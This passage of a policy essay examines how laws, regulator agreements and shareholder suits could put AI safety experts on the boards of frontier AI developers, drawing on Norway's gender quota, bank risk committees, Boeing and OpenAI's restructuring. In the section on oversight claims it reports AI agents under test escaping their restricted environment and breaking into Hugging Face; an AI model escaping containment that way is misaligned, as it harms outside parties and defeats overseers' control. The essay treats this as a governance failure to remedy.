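Some companies would have good reasons not to comply. OpenAI Group, for example, has no voting director with direct AI safety experience, but under comply-or-explain it could point to the two specialists on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. A rigid rule would force OpenAI to rearrange its boards, perhaps for little benefit.

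Anthropic would find it harder to explain its noncompliance. Its vacant seat was a good reason for a temporary shortfall in May 2026, but the reason weakens each month the seat stays empty. British companies tend to repeat their explanations, which suggests a limit on reuse. A developer could give the same explanation two years in a row, but if it did so again, the regulator would record that it had given none.

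Checking for repetition would be simple. Shrives and Brennan used Turnitin, the software universities use to detect plagiarism, to look for copied explanations. There are so few frontier developers that one official could read every explanation in an afternoon, compare it with last year's and publish a list of the companies that gave no reason.

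## Setting quotas by law

Under a comply-or-explain rule, a developer could publish an honest explanation every year and never appoint anyone. A quota removes that option because a company whose board falls short is breaking the law.

How tightly a quota binds companies depends on the details of the law. The law has to define the companies it covers so that they can't easily escape the quota, set a number and a deadline, and include a penalty that directors expect the state to impose. Four laws show how much these details vary.

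| Law | Companies covered | Requirement | Deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's gender quota | Public limited companies, listed or not | About 40% women and 40% men among the directors whom shareholders elect | Two years from December 2005 | Forced dissolution |
| US bank rule | Bank holding companies with assets of at least $50 billion | One experienced risk manager on the board's risk committee | About two years after reaching $50 billion | The Federal Reserve's general powers to issue orders and fines |
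| California's SB 826 | Listed companies with headquarters in California | One woman at first, then up to three, depending on board size | End of 2019, then end of 2021 | $100,000 fine, then $300,000 for each later violation |
| EU directive on women on boards | Listed companies registered in the EU, except small and medium-sized ones | 40% of non-executive seats or 33% of all seats for the under-represented sex | 30 June 2026 | National penalties for unfair selection or poor reporting |

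### Norway's failed voluntary phase

Norway's gender quota for boards began in February 2002, when the trade minister, Ansgar Gabrielsen, told a tabloid that he supported a compulsory quota, apparently without consulting the prime minister. *Gender Diversity* (2015), a law article, calls this a "coup by tabloid". Gabrielsen's Conservative party opposed quotas, and he withdrew his support the next day, but two weeks later the government proposed one.

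Norway's parliament passed its board gender-quota law in late 2003, but the law would not take effect if companies met the quota voluntarily by 2005. *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited* (Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn, 2022) reports that women's share of seats rose from about 5% in 2001 to 15% by December 2005. Nordic Labour Journal's *Norway pushes ahead with boardroom equality* reported that only 17% of companies had done what the government asked.

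On 1 December 2005, the new prime minister said the quota would become compulsory, probably with fines. Eight days later, the cabinet brought it into force with dissolution as the ultimate penalty. The required number depended on board size. A board of five needed at least two women and two men, and a board of nine at least four of each.

By April 2008, every company covered by the law had complied, and women held about 40% of their board seats. The state did not dissolve any company. The law allowed the government to spare a company it considered especially important to society (Bøhren and Staubo 2013, *Does mandatory gender balance work?*), so the threat of dissolution may have been weaker for the largest companies.

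The quota almost certainly caused most of the increase. Among Norway's largest private limited companies, which the law did not cover, women's share of board seats rose only from 8% in 2001 to 13% in 2013. As in Britain, the change was much smaller in the most powerful jobs. By 2013, women chaired around 10% of the covered boards and ran 5% of the listed companies.

### Did the quota cost shareholders money?

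The finance researchers Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar argued in 2012 that Norway's quota for women on boards lowered the value of companies. They compared the share prices of 94 companies listed in Oslo with those of American companies in the same industries, over the five trading days around the interview in which the trade minister, Ansgar Gabrielsen, announced the quota. The Norwegian shares did 2.6% worse on average. Companies with all-male boards did about 3.5 percentage points worse than those that already had a female director.

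Ahern and Dittmar also estimated that, over the following years, companies with all-male boards lost about 20% of their Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. They blamed the new directors' inexperience. By their count, 69% of the men who kept their seats had been chief executives, compared with 31% of the women who joined.

Eckbo and colleagues repeated the share-price test one day at a time and found no significant movement on the Friday of the interview. The fall came on the Monday, after Gabrielsen had retracted his support and a quota had become less likely. If investors were reacting to the retraction, they were disappointed that the quota had become less likely.

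It may have meant nothing, because shares in the same market tend to rise and fall together. Ahern and Dittmar's calculation treated the 94 companies as independent pieces of evidence. Eckbo and colleagues pointed out that a typical pair of Oslo companies has a correlation of about 0.1, which makes the true margin of error larger by a factor of

√(1 + 93 × 0.1) ≈ 3.2

The 94 companies therefore provided about as much information as nine unrelated ones. After this correction, neither the Friday nor the Monday movement could be distinguished from chance.

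Part of the disagreement is about when investors learned that the quota was coming. In an article from the Norwegian School of Economics, Nygaard argued that the market took it seriously only on 9 December 2005, when the expected penalty changed from fines to dissolution. His earlier study, which used a different date and sample from Ahern and Dittmar's, found that the quota had raised company values. His later work with Eckbo and Thorburn tested five announcements, including the one on 9 December, and found no effect that they could attribute to the quota. Share prices rose on one of the five dates, but parliament approved a huge gas project that day, and shares in foreign oil companies exempt from the quota rose too.

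To estimate the 20% loss, Ahern and Dittmar used each company's share of women directors in 2002 to predict how much the law would force its board to change. That method works only if the share of women has no other connection to the company's later value. But larger companies had more women directors, and the supposed damage appeared only in 2008, when the financial crisis affected companies of different sizes differently. Eckbo and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced the share of women with the company's sales. When they removed five government-controlled companies from the original analysis, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

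The case that the quota did serious damage is now weak, but with so little independent evidence, a loss of 1% or 2% could easily have gone undetected.

Bertrand, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?*, found that women appointed to boards after Norway's gender quota were better qualified than the women who had served before it. This is compatible with Ahern and Dittmar's finding because they compared the new women with men. Bertrand and colleagues also found that the gender pay gap among directors narrowed, but they saw no robust evidence of benefits for other women at the same companies.

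Norway could meet its gender quota for company boards because boards had overlooked many capable women. The number of women directors at the covered companies rose from 104 in 2001 to 581 in 2008, and most held only one seat. AI safety has no similar pool of overlooked candidates, but a quota for a handful of developers would need far fewer people.

### Companies that changed their legal form

Some Norwegian companies avoided the quota by becoming private limited companies, which were exempt but could not list their shares. Bøhren and Staubo found that 51% of the companies covered when the law passed in 2003 had become private by the time the quota became binding, excluding companies that had merged or gone bankrupt. Companies with few women on their boards were more likely to switch.

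Almost all of this happened among unlisted companies. The number of unlisted companies covered by the law fell by 49%, while the number of listed ones rose by 11%. Unlisted companies gained little from being public limited companies and could convert cheaply, whereas listed companies would have lost access to public investors by converting.

Eckbo and colleagues doubted that the quota caused these conversions. They compared unlisted companies within each year and found that those with fewer women on their boards were not significantly more likely to convert. But this comparison would miss the quota's effect if the law pushed many companies out at once, regardless of who was on their boards. Bøhren and Staubo observed that neighbouring countries without a quota did not see a similar exodus. The quota probably drove out some companies, but 51% is best treated as an upper limit.

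An AI law should apply to companies that train frontier models, whatever their legal form. A rule for listed companies would miss OpenAI, which is private, and would give other developers a reason to stay private. A developer could avoid a rule based on legal form by changing that form, but it could not stop training frontier models and remain a frontier developer. California's SB 53 already defines the companies it covers by the computing power they use in training.

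### The bank rule and Silicon Valley Bank

A quota for expertise is harder to enforce than one for women because officials have to decide who counts as an expert. The closest precedent is the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. It ordered the Federal Reserve to require risk committees at large banks. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* noted that the original threshold was $10 billion in assets. Congress raised it to $50 billion in 2018.

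Under the Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), a bank's risk committee must have a member with "experience in identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures of large, complex financial firms". The committee must meet at least quarterly, and its chair must be an independent director who has not worked for the bank in the previous three years. The rule doesn't set a minimum period of experience, list the jobs that count as experience or require the bank to publish the expert's name.

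Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and had more than $200 billion in assets, adopted nearly the same wording in its *Board Risk Committee Charter* (2022). SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed.

SVB's risk committee was the only one of the board's six committees without a chair in 2022. NACD, an association of company directors, reported that nobody on the committee had direct experience of risk management. If that is right, either SVB broke the rule or the rule's wording was loose enough to admit people who had only watched others manage risk.

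The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed SVB's collapse and concluded that the bank's directors had "failed to oversee senior leadership and hold them accountable". GARP (2023), a professional body for risk managers, quoted the review's finding that the board "lacked large bank experience". The Federal Reserve also blamed its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. SVB's case shows that an expertise quota achieves little if nobody checks the expert. One bank's failure cannot show that a real expert would have saved it, and researchers disagree about whether financial expertise makes banks safer.

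Regulators have found it hard to write a better definition. In 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, proposed that banks with at least $10 billion in assets have a committee member experienced in managing the risks of a comparable firm. Bank Director's *What's a Risk Expert?* said this "doesn't exactly nail it down". The agency withdrew the proposal in 2025.

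In a separate article, GARP argued that regulators should require direct experience of managing bank risk, and that a committee needs separate specialists in areas such as credit, technology and interest rates. GARP's members would be candidates for many of those positions, but the point about specialities is sound. A cybersecurity specialist might have satisfied the rule at SVB without noticing the danger in the bank's bonds. Similarly, an AI researcher who tests whether models can write malicious code may know little about biological weapons.

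The certification requirement in the bank rules is worth copying. Some large foreign banks must certify to the Federal Reserve every year that their committee has an experienced member, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An AI law could require the same certificate and add the director's name and qualifying jobs, so that anyone could check it.

### Why California's board laws fell

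California passed the first American quota for women on boards, SB 826, in 2018. Two years later it passed AB 979, which required the same companies to have directors who were from under-represented racial or ethnic groups or were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender. State judges in Los Angeles struck down both laws in the spring of 2022, and a federal judge also ruled against AB 979 the next year.

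The problem with California's quota laws was equal protection, the constitutional principle that government must not treat people differently without sufficient reason. Courts review laws that classify people by race especially closely, and California's courts do the same for sex. The state therefore had to prove that each law served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it. In the SB 826 case, the judge found that a general wish for more balanced boards was not enough, because California had not identified specific unlawful discrimination that the quota would remedy.

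A quota for AI safety expertise would face a much easier test because it classifies people by their work. States routinely require doctors and pilots to have particular training. A court would normally ask only whether the rule is rationally related to a legitimate purpose, and preventing severe accidents is plainly one. Courts also give legislatures a lot of room to define who qualifies, though an opponent could still argue that the definition was arbitrary.

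SB 826 also had a weak sanction. California's secretary of state, whose office was responsible for enforcing the law, warned the governor weeks before he signed it that it was probably unenforceable. California never fined a company under the law, yet women's share of board seats at the state's listed companies roughly doubled between 2018 and 2021. Their share also rose elsewhere in the country, so the law does not account for all of the increase.

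### Which state's law governs the board

An expertise quota would still face an obstacle in the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs the relations among its directors, officers and shareholders, wherever it does business. The doctrine protects companies from conflicting state requirements. If California required two safety specialists on a nine-member board, New York required three and Texas required five engineers, a company operating in all three would struggle to form a lawful board.

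OpenAI Group and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but both are Delaware corporations. In 2005, Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply a California statute on shareholder voting to a Delaware company, even though it did most of its business in California. California courts have sometimes been more willing to apply such rules. The judges who struck down SB 826 and AB 979 relied on equal protection, so they did not settle whether California could regulate the boards of companies incorporated elsewhere.

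Delaware could pass the quota itself. But incorporation fees supply a large part of the state's revenue, and dissatisfied companies can reincorporate elsewhere, as SpaceX did in Texas in 2024. American developers could avoid the quota this way, much as unlisted companies in Norway could avoid that country's quota by changing their legal form.

The doctrine would not stop Congress from setting a quota, because federal law overrides it. Congress has already required independent audit committees at listed companies and risk experts at banks. A new act also would not depend on the 1934 securities law, under which Nasdaq's diversity rule failed.

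Lawmakers could also make a qualified board a condition of doing something the government already regulates. Federal law does this for American airlines, which must have US citizens in at least two-thirds of their board seats. California could try a similar condition for releasing powerful models in the state. The Supreme Court has allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even when the farms are outside the state. However, a court might see a condition about directors as an indirect attempt to regulate the board, so a state law of this kind would be legally risky.

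### What the EU directive would miss

The EU's 2022 directive on women on boards is softer than Norway's law. A company that misses the 40% or 33% target must choose directors by clear criteria set in advance. When two candidates are equally qualified, it must generally prefer the one from the under-represented sex. It must also publish its reasons for missing the target and its plans to meet it. EU countries must penalise companies that ignore these duties, but they don't have to penalise a company that fulfils them and still misses the target.

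A safety-expertise quota modelled on the EU's Women on Boards Directive would achieve almost nothing, because the directive covers only listed companies with registered offices in the EU. That excludes all the American developers, as well as France's Mistral, which is not listed. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, so European legislators who wanted a quota should add it to that act's requirements for the most capable models.

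### A quota for AI developers

No bill in Congress or the legislatures of California and New York appears to require boards to include directors with safety expertise. Two of the best-known proposals did not address boards. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered safety plans, audits and the ability to shut models down. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, covered government testing. The nearest academic proposal, from Fan and Nguyen, would require AI start-ups to have a safety committee.

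A workable federal quota might have these terms:

- It covers any company that trains models above SB 53's computing threshold and has annual revenue above $500 million, whatever its legal form.
- The board that can stop a release must have at least two independent, safety-qualified directors with votes, one of whom has direct AI safety experience.
- Companies have 12 months to comply, and six months to replace a qualified director who leaves.
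- Each year, the company publishes the directors' names and qualifying jobs, and a regulator can reject anyone who does not meet the written test.
- A company that misses the deadline pays 0.1% of its annual revenue for each month of delay. After a year, it may not release a more capable model until it complies.

If the regulator accepted the directors as independent, OpenAI would already meet the second term through the Foundation's board, and Anthropic would need one appointment.

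The fine needs to be large because SB 826's $300,000 fine would not deter a frontier developer. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion earns that much in about three minutes, while 0.1% of its revenue is $50 million. Few people would believe a government threat to dissolve a company that millions of people and businesses rely on. A threat to stop its next release is more believable, but carrying it out would also punish customers. Two badly timed resignations could bring a company closer to that penalty, though the six months allowed for finding a replacement reduce the risk.

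The strongest objection to a quota is that it would write a definition of safety expertise into law while the field is still changing. Congress could set the number of directors who must have this expertise in the statute and let a regulator update the test for it every few years. Companies would lobby for a looser test each time, as they did over audit committee experts, so the regulator should have to publish the names of current directors whom any change would newly qualify.

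Congress is unlikely to pass a quota soon because President Trump opposes new AI safety rules. A future Congress could make a quota easier to accept by copying Norway's voluntary phase, so that the quota would lapse if every covered developer complied by a set date. When Norwegian companies fell short, the cabinet had to decide whether to activate the law. An American quota should take effect automatically if developers fall short, because they would otherwise spend the voluntary period lobbying against activation.

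## Writing seats into agreements with regulators and courts

Outsiders can sometimes win a board seat without a new law, but only if they can withhold something the company badly wants, such as permission for a restructuring or an end to a lawsuit. The company may then accept conditions about its board in exchange.

An agreement that creates a board seat binds only the company that signs it. Its terms depend on how much each side wanted a deal, and there is usually no chance to ask for more after signing. Enforcement depends on the regulator or plaintiff who signed, while others can only monitor compliance and complain about violations.

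Such a deal can bind even companies whose founders control the shareholder vote. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, required Facebook (now Meta) to pay $5 billion and set up a privacy committee of independent directors to settle charges that it had misled users about privacy. Mark Zuckerberg could not dismiss the committee's members on his own. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, so it may one day negotiate with them too.

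### What OpenAI gave up in October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left its nonprofit with a minority stake and no control over the business. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, and the Attorneys General of both states supervise charities. Either could have gone to court to stop the plan. Delay would also have been expensive, because SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, could cut its promised funding if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025.

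Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, spent a year reviewing OpenAI's recapitalization and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and months of bargaining over the details followed. Bonta credited "extensive negotiations" for the concessions in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

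The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed includes these terms on oversight:

- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the OpenAI Foundation. It can order measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- OpenAI Group must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
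- The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and stay off the company's. He may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the papers that its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about AI safety.
- A majority of the company's directors must be independent, in the opinion of the company's own board.
- Within a year of the restructuring, at least one more Foundation director must also stay off the company's board.

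None of these terms requires any director to know anything about AI safety. The California agreement names Zico Kolter, a safety researcher, as the first chair, but it does not require the same background of his successor or of the other director who serves only the Foundation. The Attorneys General were trying to secure loyalty to the mission, and they left OpenAI to decide what expertise directors should have.

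OpenAI Group's charter must also require its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they deal with safety and security. This weakens the case for keeping safety specialists off the company's board. A specialist there would not have to weigh safety against profit when voting on a release, though she would have to on other matters, such as the budget.

The California agreement sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and ends only if both sides consent in writing. It sets no fine for missing a deadline. Its only parties are the Attorney General and the nonprofit, so the public has no obvious way to enforce it. Executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", a remark that Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025)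 quoted with approval. But Attorneys General are elected, and their successors may have other priorities.

### Filling the second seat

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on 20 commitments. It rated the company compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It saw possible or partial breaches of four and could not judge the other three. One of those three concerned the second Foundation-only seat, which was still empty because the two bank chiefs appointed in July had joined both boards.

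On 9 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano would join only the Foundation's board. The announcement came 49 days before the deadline of 28 October 2026, one year after the restructuring closed.

California's clause calls for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, but the meaning of "current" is unclear. If it meant someone already on that board in October 2025, OpenAI would have had to remove an existing director from the company's board, and appointing a newcomer would not have been enough. Delaware's summary of its terms calls only for two directors, including the chair, who are not on the company's board, and Christiano clearly satisfies that. Even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

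The site still criticizes OpenAI for doing the "bare minimum" at the last minute. OpenAI acted seven weeks early, but the "bare minimum" criticism is fair. OpenAI could have reduced the overlap between the two boards by moving some directors off the company's board, but it chose to add one person instead.

The OpenAI Foundation linked the appointment to the commitments it had made to the Attorneys General. Those commitments explain why someone had to fill the seat by October, but not why OpenAI picked an alignment researcher, which may have had more to do with other events that summer.

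OpenAI chose a director whose views were unlikely to reassure investors. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable, and he wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also asked the public to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

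A board seat is unusually easy to verify because anyone can read a list of directors. The contract behind the Safety and Security Committee's approval right, however, is secret, as is the September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's powers. OpenAI has also not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Outsiders can therefore confirm that Christiano holds the seat, but not how much power it gives him.

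OpenAI's annual report on its mission could fill some of these gaps. The California agreement requires a "fully public" report at least once a year showing progress towards the mission, but it doesn't set a publication date or specify any other contents. OpenAI had not published one by early September, and Not For Private Gain then expected the first around the anniversary. Whether OpenAI met that date is unconfirmed. The group wanted the report to cover how the committee had used its powers, who had told it about safety incidents, and which directors OpenAI considers independent. OpenAI could arguably comply without including any of this, so a future agreement should list the required contents.

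### Whether the promises survive a share sale

OpenAI filed for a share sale in June 2026 and now plans to hold it in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. The Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors comes from a special class of stock called Class N, which is unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N. Under the California agreement, the Foundation keeps this power for as long as it holds the stock, even after a stock market listing.

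The Foundation's board can give up the stock, however. It must tell the Attorney General 21 days before it agrees to a change that would materially reduce the Foundation's rights. This notice gives the state time to sue or negotiate, but no power to veto the change. The Foundation must also pay for any experts the state hires to study the change. A share sale that left Class N untouched might not trigger the notice requirement.

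The committee's approval right is less certain because it depends on the secret contract. The Foundation must warn the Attorney General before making material changes to the committee's authority. But outsiders would not know if the contract already had a clause ending the right when the company goes public. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the right will survive, which OpenAI could do in one sentence.

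New shareholders would also get a share in a power that already exists. Under OpenAI Group's charter, as Not For Private Gain described it, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. On a board of nine, that is three people a year. The Foundation held 26% of the company when the restructuring closed. If the threshold is two-thirds of all shares and the Foundation opposes a removal, the share of the other stock that has to support it is

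0.667 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.90

If the Foundation's stake fell to 20%, the figure would be 83%. Shareholders would rarely reach either figure, so the threat to a safety-minded director on the company's board is small. Kolter's and Christiano's seats on the Foundation's board are safer still, because shareholders have no vote there.

### The ice-cream case that helped Boeing's shareholders

Boeing's shareholders had no restructuring to block, so their bargaining power came from a lawsuit. The suit was strong largely because of an earlier case, Marchand v. Barnhill, which involved the ice cream maker Blue Bell.

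In 2015, Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with listeria killed three people in the United States. The company recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, sued the directors and managers on the company's behalf.

Since the 1996 Caremark case, Delaware's courts have recognised that directors have a duty to oversee the company. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore that system's warnings. A shareholder has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Judges had dismissed nearly all of these claims before trial, and a lower court dismissed Marchand's too.

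In June 2019, in Marchand v. Barnhill, Delaware's Supreme Court revived a lawsuit by a shareholder, Marchand, against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell. The company made only ice cream, so the court considered food safety "mission critical". Marchand alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and that managers had received several reports of contamination but no rule required them to tell the directors. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court held that this showed what managers did, but that the board still needed its own way to monitor the risk. The defendants later settled for $60 million.

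A company can shield its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. Directors who lose a motion to dismiss a bad-faith claim may have to pay damages themselves and answer embarrassing questions under oath. This gives them good reason to settle, and agreeing to change the board costs them nothing personally.

The crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it, and accepted management's assurances after the first crash that the plane was safe. These alleged facts closely resembled those in the Blue Bell case. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn relied on Marchand in letting the claim against the directors proceed. The parties announced a settlement two months later.

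Insurers paid the settlement money. Besides the seats for directors with relevant experience, Boeing agreed to keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate, publish an annual safety report, and appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from employees doing safety work for the regulator.

### Boeing after the settlement

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of a 737 Max 9 minutes after the plane left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the two seats beside the hole were empty. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel in September 2023 to repair damaged rivets, but nobody recorded the job, so nobody checked that the bolts went back.

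In June 2025, the investigators blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. They also criticised the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for failing to deal with repeated problems in the company's record-keeping. The New York Times reported that Boeing had failed 33 of the 89 checks in an FAA audit after the accident. In February 2024, a separate expert panel, which Congress had set up before the door plug failed, reported a "disconnect" on safety between senior management and the rest of the company.

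The settlement did not fix Boeing in two years, but it is harder to determine whether the new directors achieved anything. Boeing had created a board safety committee in 2019, and in 2021, before the settlement, it had recruited David Joyce, who used to run General Electric's jet-engine business, and Stayce Harris, a retired Air Force general and airline pilot. The requirement therefore partly confirmed a change already under way. A board also needs more than two years to change how a company with well over 100,000 employees builds aircraft, and no one can observe how Boeing would have done without the settlement.

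The wording was also loose, but a tighter definition would probably not have helped the board discover the problem with the bolts. Even an excellent accident investigator on the board would have relied on factory records, and in this case there was no record. A safety director at an AI developer would face the same difficulty if nobody logged a failed test.

The US Justice Department's separate agreement with Boeing shows how much enforcement depends on the agency that signed it. In January 2021, prosecutors agreed to drop a fraud charge over the 737 Max if Boeing improved its compliance programme. In May 2024, they concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the terms of the plea, and in 2025, under a new administration, the department decided to drop the case in return for further payments and promises. Relatives of the crash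 victims objected but could not make prosecutors continue.

### A Marchand claim against an AI developer

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors have the same duty of oversight. Safety is plausibly mission critical for a company that depends on a single kind of product and warns that the product could be catastrophic. An AI developer's directors would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's directors if their board never discussed dangerous-capability tests.

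Both companies have safety committees, though, so the first kind of breach would be hard to prove. A shareholder would probably have to show that directors saw warnings and knowingly did nothing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The public doesn't know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee. If its members knew and failed to act, a shareholder might have a claim against them. If nobody told them, a court would ask whether OpenAI had a system for reporting such incidents to the committee, and even a mediocre system would usually be enough to defeat the claim.

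Delaware's courts are also reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks that turn out badly when the company has broken no law. In 2020, Russian hackers used software made by SolarWinds to break into its customers' networks. Shareholders sued, alleging that the board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. A judge dismissed the suit in 2022, partly because the company had not violated any cybersecurity law. Blue Bell and Boeing, by contrast, both operated under detailed safety regulation.

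California's SB 53 narrows that gap by making it illegal for a large developer to violate its own safety framework. Directors who knowingly allowed a violation would be in a much weaker legal position than SolarWinds's directors were. The law also requires quarterly reports to directors on concerns raised by staff, which would make it harder for directors to claim ignorance.

A shareholder still has to sue, and generally must have owned the stock when the failure happened, so people who bought Anthropic's shares in November cannot sue over what its board did in the summer. OpenAI's shareholders are mostly investors and employees, who may not want to sue before the company goes public. Any damages go to the company, not the public. Only harm to the company counts, so a disaster that killed strangers would matter through the fines, lawsuits and lost business that followed.

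The claim is therefore a poor way to prevent a first disaster. It is more useful afterwards, when directors are frightened and shareholders can ask for a board seat for a safety expert as part of a settlement. It may help with prevention mainly because company lawyers now advise boards to put safety on the agenda and keep minutes to prove it.

### The next negotiation

Bonta's office has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's unfair competition law, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian trade-press report that cites MediaPost. The state alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, and it wants money and a court order against the practices it considers unlawful. Many suits of this kind settle, so California may soon have another opportunity to write board seats into an agreement.

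The state should first seek an order to fix the failures to contain and monitor AI agents that preceded the attack, since this would do more good immediately than a board seat. If asking for a director means accepting weaker controls, the state should choose the controls. But a monitoring order can become outdated within a year or two as models change, while a competent director can ask about whatever replaces them. OpenAI may also find the seat easy to grant, since two qualified people already attend its board meetings without a vote.

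The existing agreements each supply part of a good clause. OpenAI's gives its safety committee real power without asking its members to know anything about safety. Boeing's asked for experience but described it vaguely. A settlement with OpenAI could combine them:

> For seven years, at least one voting director of OpenAI Group will be independent and have direct AI safety experience, under the test attached to this agreement. That director will receive every report of a serious safety incident at the same time as the chief executive. OpenAI will publish the director's name and qualifying experience. If the seat falls vacant, OpenAI will fill it within six months or pay 0.1% of its annual revenue for each further month.

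The second sentence is there because of Boeing's missing bolts, although it works only if staff report incidents. The attached test would stop OpenAI from deciding for itself who qualifies. Since Kolter and Christiano fill the two Foundation-only seats, OpenAI would probably have to recruit a third specialist, and the state should allow enough time to find a good one.

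## Recruiting, vetting and equipping the directors

If California makes OpenAI recruit a third specialist, the search will probably begin with a dozen people everyone in the field already knows. Many of them work for a developer, own shares in one, or run a group that tests a developer's models. OpenAI would need a longer list, and before agreeing to serve, candidates would want to know what help they would get.

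### How many people could do the job

A recruiter can build most of the list of candidates from public documents. Research papers on dangerous capabilities and safeguards list their authors, and evaluation groups and government institutes publish the names of many senior staff. The recruiter then has to find out who employs each person, what they own and whether they would accept a board seat.

No complete list of this kind seems to be public, so the table below relies on assumptions. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the size of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. The middle column is based on the assumptions that the number has since grown to 800 and that a quarter of these people are senior enough to join a board and would meet the strict test for expertise. The percentages are also assumptions, and each applies to the people left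 after the previous step.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior people who meet the strict test for expertise | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Remove developers' current employees (60%, 50%, 40%) | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| Remove officials whose governments bar them from serving (20%, 15%, 10%) | 32 | 85 | 162 |
| Remove people who would keep shares in the developer or a rival (30%, 20%, 10%) | 22 | 68 | 146 |
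| Remove people with other disqualifying ties to the developer or a rival (50%, 40%, 30%) | 11 | 41 | 102 |
| Remove people who would refuse or would make poor directors (80%, 70%, 60%) | 2 | 12 | 41 |

These are estimates for one typical developer. If eight developers each needed one such director, the middle estimate would provide just enough candidates and the low one far too few. The range is too wide to support a claim that candidates are plentiful or that they don't exist. A recruiter could narrow it within a few weeks by listing real names and calling people.

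The last row is probably the easiest to change. If half the remaining people dropped out instead of 70%, the middle estimate would rise from 12 to 20. Better support for directors could therefore enlarge the pool much faster than training new researchers.

The conflicts in the row on other ties may become more common. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Their privileged access to unreleased models means that none of their heads would qualify as independent at OpenAI under the draft clause. The White House Accord also commits five other companies to outside assessment, which will create more ties of this kind. Some of these people may do more good as assessors than as directors.

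Research funding creates a less obvious tie. Many safety nonprofits depend on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Excluding everyone who has received its grants would remove a large part of the field. It makes more sense to disclose the grants and exclude only people whose jobs depend on them.

### Norway's "golden skirts"

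Norway's gender quota made hundreds of companies look for women directors at about the same time. Companies kept approaching some of the same experienced women, and newspapers nicknamed the busiest "golden skirts". Cathrine Seierstad and Tore Opsahl mapped Norwegian boards from 2002 to 2009 in *For the few not the many?* (2011) and found a small elite of women who each held several seats. But most women on the boards they studied held only one seat, so companies also found new people.

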